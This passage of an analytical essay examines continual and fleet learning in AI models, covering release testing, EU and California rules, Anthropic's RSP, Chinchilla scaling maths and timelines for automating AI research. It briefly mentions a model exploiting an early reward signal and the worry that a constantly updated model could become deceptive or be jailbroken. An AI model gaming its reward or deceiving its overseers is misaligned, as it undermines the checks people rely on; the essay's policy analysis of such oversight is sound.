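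The developer can avoid some of the wait in two ways. It can train on old ledgers, which record whether thousands of customers paid or defaulted, though these show the results of people's decisions rather than the model's. It can also use an early sign, such as whether the first instalment arrived on time. An early sign shortens the cycle but is easier for the model to exploit. A model rewarded for first instalments might learn to favour customers who pay once and then stop.

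### Why testing limits the pace

More computers can speed up training, but some tests take a fixed amount of time. If a group of experts needs two weeks to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, a developer that produces a new version every five hours will have 67 newer ones before the experts finish. The developer must then either hold back those versions or assume the experts' findings still apply to them.

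Frequent releases also make it more likely that an error gets past testing. If each release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious fault that the tests missed, a developer making four releases a year would have a 0.4% chance of releasing such a fault that year. With a release every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, the chance would be 83%. This exaggerates the danger, because a five-hour update changes the model much less than a new version does, and the developer can replace a bad checkpoint within hours. But a fault that gets through reaches every copy, while a human accountant's misunderstanding affects only her own work.

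Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that almost all current safety techniques aim to make a fixed set of weights behave well. He knows of little research on how to guarantee that a constantly changing model will never become deceptive or be jailbroken by prompts designed to get around its safeguards. He compares the task to raising children and hoping that common sense and basic values will protect them from whatever they encounter later. Stephanie Chan likewise warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI models assume a single, static base model.

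Fleet learning is easier to test than individual learning in one respect, because one set of tests covers every copy. If a thousand copies each changed their own weights at work, the developer would have a thousand different models to test, and each might change again the next day.

### Inspection or a check before each release?

Patel thinks daily updates would make the usual approach to regulation obsolete. Many proposals require a developer to test a model after training and before deployment, but he expects that there will no longer be a distinct moment between the two. If governments want safety evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the developer. He also thinks it would be a mistake to commit to any system of safety regulation now, when nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year.

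Inspections can catch a gradual change that is too small to notice from one version to the next, and they can cover models that a developer uses only internally. They also suit copies that learn individually, which may have no release date.

But quarterly inspections come too late for some kinds of harm. With a five-hour update cycle, inspectors would see about one version in 440. If a fault appeared at a random time between two inspections and nobody else noticed it, customers would use the faulty model for about six weeks, on average, before the inspectors arrived. That delay may be acceptable for a misclassified deposit, which the firm can correct, but not for a model that has started helping people break into computer networks.

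Patel's objection is also weaker for pooled retraining than for individual learning, because each checkpoint still has a release date. Automated tests like Cursor's can't replace two weeks of expert testing, but a developer could run them on every checkpoint and repeat the longer tests at fixed intervals, or sooner if the model had changed a lot. The automated tests should also compare each checkpoint with the last version that experts examined, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed to a model that nobody would have approved.

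### What the rules require when a model changes

The EU already combines the two kinds of check. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points they choose in advance, such as after a set period or amount of training. They must also complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market.

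A developer must complete another full assessment before releasing a deliberate change to a released model if the change materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The code's examples include further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. The developer needn't repeat parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Exceptions include cases where the model hasn't changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month.

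Under these rules, a developer could release minor updates every five hours without a full assessment each time. But it is hard to tell when many minor updates add up to a material change. The code sets no numerical threshold, so the developer has to judge.

California leaves even more to the developer. The state's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and RL. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and explain in a published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. National Law Review lists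 the transparency report among the obligations already in force.

The law requires disclosure, but a developer doesn't have to wait for the state's approval. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a similar schedule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports are in addition to the assessments at each model release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request an outside review of the reports. This is close to what Patel proposes,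 except that the company writes the report and its own trust decides whether to request the review.

### The pressure to release early

Testing is the easiest of the five steps to cut short. A developer can decide to test for one week instead of four, but it can't make an auditor object sooner. Patel expects competition to push developers to shorten testing once models learn mainly from deployment. By his account, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. If deployment were the main source of improvement, the company would have given up four months of learning. A competitor with a worse model could release it earlier and use the extra experience to catch up.

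The example is not clear-cut. Some outside customers evidently had a version before June, since Anthropic offers instructions for moving from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Anthropic also had a safety reason to hold back. It described the public model, Fable 5, as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, and warned that without safeguards people could misuse its abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. On some topics, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. An earlier release would also have let Anthropic learn from only part of the four months of extra traffic, because it doesn't train on business customers' sessions by default.

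A four-month lead would also shrink over time if new situations became rare quickly. If two developers have equally many users and one releases its model four months before the other, then a year after the second release the first developer has 16 months of experience and the second has 12. If the number of distinct situations a fleet meets grows with the square root of its experience (*s* = 2), the first fleet has met only about 15% more of them. Patel expects the lead to grow instead, because he thinks a better model attracts more users with harder and more useful work, and their feedback improves the model further. His prediction depends on how many customers choose a model for its quality and allow the developer to train on their sessions.

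A developer under this pressure could release a model to a small group of customers while testing continues, and start learning from their work without exposing everyone to an untested model. But the early group is likely to be large organisations with security teams, so the fleet would still learn nothing about construction firms until the general release.

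## Does fleet learning make human-like sample efficiency unnecessary?

A developer may still profit from a model that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person, because it pays for them only once. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient in training" their models "and still be wildly in the green". He imagines someone who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would take too long to learn and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI model with the same handicap can be an excellent investment, because the developer spreads the cost of training over billions of sessions.

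He acknowledges the inefficiency, saying that each new skill takes hundreds of human experts to write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. The companies that sell this material earn billions of dollars a year. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while in RL the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

### When pooling pays

Suppose training the shared model in a skill costs *F*, teaching it to one learner individually costs *c*, and *N* learners would otherwise have to acquire it. Pooling is cheaper when

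*F* < *N* × *c*.

Suppose a skill costs $10 million to train. That comes to $10 per user if a million users need it, but $500,000 per site if only 20 sites do. If training a person in the same skill costs $5,000, pooling breaks even at 2,000 learners. With a million users, the developer could spend up to 500 times as much before pooling lost its advantage, but with 20 sites it would have to cut the cost to a hundredth to break even.

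The number of learners needed to break even changes if we compare costs instead of counting examples. If the model needs a million times as many examples as a person but each costs a hundredth as much, the threshold is 10,000 learners. If experts have to write every example by hand, each may cost more than a practice example for a trainee, which would raise the threshold above a million.

The break-even point also depends on how much individual learning costs. If a copy could learn the skill at its own site for $50 worth of computation, pooling would need 200,000 learners to break even instead of 2,000. Amortisation therefore makes human-like sample efficiency unnecessary for many skills only as long as nobody has developed it. If somebody did, individual learning would become cheaper for many skills that a few thousand customers share.

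A developer must also recover its costs before rivals copy the skill. Patel cites an estimate that open models are four months behind the best closed ones, and thinks this is because rivals can distil a model's training data through its public API. To recover the $10 million in four months, the developer needs $2.50 a month from each of a million seats, which is easy, or $125,000 a month from each of 20 sites. If the skill goes out of date every year, the developer has to pay much of the $10 million again.

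### Would a larger model close the gap?

Pooling might matter less if larger models learned more from each example. Patel considers this possibility because the human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, while he estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. If a weight does about as much as a synapse, the brain is about 20 times as large as these models.

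His answer uses a formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 after training more than 400 language models. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model they trained according to their results. If a model has *P* weights and trains on *D* tokens, its error in predicting text is

*E* + *A*/*P*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term comes from having too few weights and the third from having too little data. The training computation is roughly proportional to *P* × *D*, so with a fixed budget, a developer that increases the weights by 1% has to reduce the data by 1%. This lowers the second term by *α*% and raises the third by *β*%. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

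*α* × *A*/*P*^*α* = *β* × *B*/*D*^*β*.

The second term is therefore *β*/*α* times the third, and together they equal (1 + *β*/*α*) × *B*/*D*^*β*. If the developer now adds weights without limit, the second term disappears. It can then cut the data to a smaller amount *D′*, at which the third term alone is as large as the two terms were before:

*B*/*D′*^*β* = (1 + *β*/*α*) × *B*/*D*^*β*.

Solving for the saving in data gives

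*D*/*D′* = (1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*).

With the original constants, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. The result doesn't depend on *A*, *B* or *E*, so it is the same for small and large models.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the published constants even less accurate. Their values, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examines uncertainty about how many weights the original models had, and reports that the main results held under three interpretations.

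The same formula shows what a more realistic increase in size would achieve:

| Increase in weights | Data needed, original constants | Data needed, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1/3.7 | 1/3.5 |
| 20 times (Patel's figure for the brain) | 1/4.5 | 1/4.1 |
| 100 times | 1/6.0 | 1/5.3 |
| Unlimited | 1/8.5 | 1/7.1 |

Patel thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample efficient than models, so he concludes that they must be on a different curve. His conclusion follows if the formula holds for much larger models and the developer started from the best split between weights and data. Many developers don't, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention models with 2,000 training tokens per weight, a hundred times the usual optimum of about 20. Such a model has too few weights for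 its data. By the re-estimated formula, unlimited weights would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 160. Patel's assumption of the best split suits the largest models better, since 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion weights is 20 tokens per weight.

The formula also describes one way of training, which was not designed to save data. Kim and colleagues studied how well a developer could do with only 200 million tokens but unlimited computation. With the usual methods, larger models eventually got worse because they fitted the training text too closely. A much stronger penalty on large weights, 30 times the standard setting for the largest models, solved this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Together, three models with 300 million weights each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

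They estimated that these changes together would cut the data needed by a factor of 5.17, given unlimited computation. In a separate test with mathematical text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving. Multiplying 17.5 by the 8.5 from unlimited size gives about 150, though this probably counts some of the gain twice. A saving that large would greatly help a fleet short of examples, but it's still well below Patel's lowest figure.

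Some methods that appear to save data just use more computation instead. Several researchers have trained models on artificial patterns before real language and reported better predictions afterwards. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) confirms that this can help when real text is scarce and the artificial training is added to the usual training. But when both methods used the same total computation, training on real text alone did at least as well. A developer whose fleet has recorded few examples of a rare fraud might accept the extra computation, but one with plenty of logs would gain nothing.

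### Is the comparison with people fair?

The million-fold gap comes from dividing a model's training data by the language a child takes in. With 10 trillion training tokens the ratio is 50,000, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million. But a child also brings years of other experience to each new task. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much this helps by redrawing a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise its objects. Players took under two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 to finish the redrawn version. A learning program that starts with random weights has no prior knowledge of the objects in any game, so comparing it with a person mostly measures what the person already knew.

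This objection is weaker for a model that has finished its basic training, because it also already knows a lot. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, while a trained model still seems to need something like that.

sdan, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the figure but argues that it measures the wrong loop. A trained model can read the manual for an unfamiliar programming language and start using it within seconds, faster than any person. If this counts as learning, models may already be more sample efficient than people at some tasks. But this is in-context learning, and Patel is talking about learning that lasts.

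People can also choose what to learn next. Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that a learner who picks the most informative examples may in theory need exponentially fewer of them, which could explain the entire gap in sample efficiency. He doubts that it does, because the things children choose to explore don't seem especially informative. A commercial fleet has less choice than a child, since its customers decide what it works on.

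Another problem is using prediction error to measure learning. Language models predict the next token better than people do, yet people are better at many jobs, so equal error doesn't mean equal ability. A small fall in error might also bring a much larger improvement in how quickly a model learns something new. The Chinchilla formula doesn't rule this out, but it gives no reason to expect it.

The important ratio for fleet learning is how many times more examples a *trained* model needs than a person to make a lasting change. Nobody has a good general measurement of it. If the ratio is 100, as the professors suggest, pooling takes fewer examples in total than separate learning at human efficiency once more than 100 learners share a skill, but if it's a million, that holds only for the most common skills. The dispute over the gap is mostly about how many jobs pooling can work for. Pooling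 is already worthwhile for skills that almost every customer uses.

### Common tasks or whole jobs?

Some people think pooling is enough for most valuable work because many workers do the same tasks. A developer can train a model on the usual work of accountants or analysts, and Patel takes AI companies' growing revenue as evidence that this is worth a great deal even without human-like sample efficiency. Transformer quotes two people who go further. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts researchers from scaling up current systems. He expects scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz thinks models at roughly current levels would transform the economy even if they never learned continually.

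But being good at most tasks may not be enough to do a job. Suppose a bookkeeping copy makes 100 decisions a day and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will have only a 37% chance of getting through a day without a mistake. If it can identify the unusual decision and pass it to a person, that person has to make one decision a day instead of 100. Otherwise, somebody has to check all 100. A model that handles only common cases is therefore much more valuable if it can recognise uncommon ones.

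Patel doesn't expect common tasks to add up to whole jobs, with or without the kind of written notes he criticises in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Even in software, where pooling has worked best, he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, because AI makes them more useful. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also considers the lack of continual learning a major obstacle, according to Transformer.

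Patel underestimates how far firms can adapt. The building firm books deposits in an unusual way because nobody had a reason to change it. If the standard method let a cheap model keep the books, the firm might well switch, much as firms already change their routines to fit new software. Each firm that switched would leave copies with one less local rule to learn. But the firm can't standardise its customers, or the site managers whose estimates its accountant has learned to interpret. Individual learning would still be useful for that part of the job, though that part alone may not justify a full-time employee.

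### Could pooling automate AI research first?

A developer could avoid training its model for every job if the model learned one job, AI research, particularly well. Patel describes this as the AI companies' plan. The automated researchers would then find a learning method as sample efficient as a person's. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research would soon be automated from end to end.

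AI research suits fleet learning better than most work. The developer employs the researchers, owns the records and can see when its copies fail. Much of the work is programming, which can be checked with tests. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) nevertheless describes a shortage of data at this stage as plausible. There is plenty of code to learn from, but little data that demonstrates research taste, such as choosing which experiment to run. Developers might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the work.

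Systems that learn inefficiently might still invent a more efficient way to learn, just as an engineer can design an aircraft without being able to fly. Sample efficiency is also fairly easy to test. A researcher can train two models on the same small dataset and see which does better, as Kim and colleagues did, and the copies could run thousands of such tests. But a method that does better with 200 million tokens might fail in a model thousands of times larger, and checking that would take much more computation.

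Forethought expects the new learning method to carry over to other work, because learning methods generalise much better than trained models. The same training algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Today's language models use the transformer, which researchers developed for text but which also works for images and sound. If the new method needed no more examples than a person does, developers could gather the data for most jobs in a few months.

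Forethought's analysis identifies two things that would slow this down:

- **New techniques lack explanations.** Today's models understand the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, most of which people wrote. If AI researchers invent a replacement, they will have only a few papers of their own to learn from, and weak sample efficiency will make that a serious handicap. They could write a large and varied set of examples, but this takes time and computation.
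- **Better data become harder to find.** Developers have improved their data partly by selecting good human work and paying experts for more. Once the models are better than the experts, they have to produce something better than any existing example. They can do this by thinking for longer or by practising on tasks with checkable answers, but it is more work than copying an expert.

Forethought argues that these handicaps would delay an acceleration without preventing it. Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The whole series then takes 24 months. If the handicaps make every step take 50% longer, the series takes 36 months, but each step still takes half as long as the one before.

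This assumes the handicap stays the same at every step. If each step compounded the handicap by another 50%, the series would take 72 months. If the handicap doubled at every step, progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought gives a reason to expect a constant handicap, since every new technique starts without a library of explanations, but nobody has data on this.

Computing power may be a bigger problem than data. Some training improvements help only larger models, and Forethought suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. It thinks this could well prevent the acceleration.

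### What if the data don't exist yet?

Reed argues that models will have to learn most jobs by being deployed in them, and doubts that better learning methods would be enough. He asks how far AI programming would have come if the internet had never existed, and guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for its absence. At $50 an hour, 20 billion hours would cost $1 trillion, or $10,000 for each of 100 million users. Reed thinks most jobs today are in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

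He also doubts that researchers in a data centre could find a very good continual learning method. To compare methods, they would need a varied set of real problems. Forethought replies that the researchers would have some real tasks to check against. But AI companies mostly have programming and research tasks, and a method that does best on those may depend on tests and quick results, which a bookkeeper or a sales manager doesn't have.

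Reed and Forethought agree that a model needs data from each job, and disagree mainly about how long this would take. If copies learned as quickly as the accountant, a thousand copies in a thousand firms would each know the work after six months and have 500 years of experience between them. Reed's argument would then imply a delay of months for jobs where results come quickly. The delay would be longer where results take years to appear or customers won't let an untrained copy practise on them.

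If Reed is right, organisations with detailed records of real work are in a stronger bargaining position than they realise. AI companies might also run businesses themselves, one industry at a time, because this would give them the practice and the results. He thinks governments may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do with models internally, since the most important progress would happen in the open.

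### What each view implies for timelines

| View | What has to happen | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling is enough for most valuable work | Developers train models on one common task after another | Gradual, and already under way |
| Whole jobs need individual learning | Somebody solves continual learning | Patel gave even odds by 2032 |
| Pooling only has to automate AI research | Copies match human researchers and find a better learning method | Slow at first, then very fast |
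| The data don't exist before deployment | Firms adopt AI and share records, job by job | Slower, at the pace of adoption |

Kokotajlo's reply to Patel in June 2025 shows how much the choice between these views affects a forecast. He said their only serious disagreement was over continual learning. He gave even odds of it being solved by 2028, while Patel's date was 2032. His date was earlier because he expected AI systems to program better than the best people by about early 2028, not because he claimed to know of an easier solution. Better programming would speed up research on algorithms, so an innovation that otherwise seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. Without that speedup, his argument would give no reason to prefer 2028 to 2032.

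Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reports. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. They may have seen unpublished results, but their company also benefits from optimism. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was much less hopeful. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out which problem it was trying to solve, and keep its old memories, and that nobody had demonstrated this. The published experiments with notes and adapters are closer to Liu's assessment, since the best system in the tests by Asawa and colleagues achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement.

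A small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers found little agreement about whether AI systems will learn continually. Seven researchers estimated the chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. Six answered a question about the first AI systems able to do most full-time jobs or the work that earns more than half of all wages, and four of them thought these systems would more likely than not learn continually.

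Anyone who holds both majority views should expect such systems to take more than three years, because the systems would probably need a form of learning that probably won't be widespread by then. But the survey doesn't show how many respondents held both views. Its organisers call it low-effort, and answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points, so it is better evidence of disagreement than of any particular date.

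### If both kinds of learning worked

Suppose each copy meets a certain invoicing error once in 1,000 days. The table shows how long it takes to gather enough examples to learn from.

| | Needs 1,000 examples | Needs 2 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1,000,000 days | 2,000 days |
| 1,000 copies that share what they learn | 1,000 days | 2 days |

Better sample efficiency makes learning 500 times as fast by reducing the number of examples needed, and pooling makes it 1,000 times as fast by increasing the number that arrive each day. These gains multiply, so together they make learning 500,000 times as fast.

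Each kind of learning could also improve the other. Pooled retraining would give every copy a better start, just as an experienced accountant settles into a new firm faster than a graduate. A copy that had learned its firm's habits would do more of the work correctly, which would give the developer better examples for retraining. The gain would be largest for lessons from a single site, because extra copies elsewhere don't help with those. A copy that needed three examples would learn about the supplier's duplicate invoices in three weeks instead of 19 years.

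Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ computing operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. If a model learned as efficiently as a person and used no more computation per example, one such run would cover more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. He thought this would quickly produce vastly superhuman systems, unless efficient learning needed far more computation.

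The full multiplication applies to a single lesson, not to everything a fleet could learn. If the number of distinct situations a fleet encounters grows with the square root of its experience, a fleet that needed 500 times fewer examples of each could master only about 22 times as many situations. The developer would also have to combine what the copies had learned, and current merging methods tend to lose isolated facts. Neither more copies nor better learning would save time when a lesson depends on a future event, such as an auditor's letter due in January, because even a copy that can learn from one example has to wait for it.
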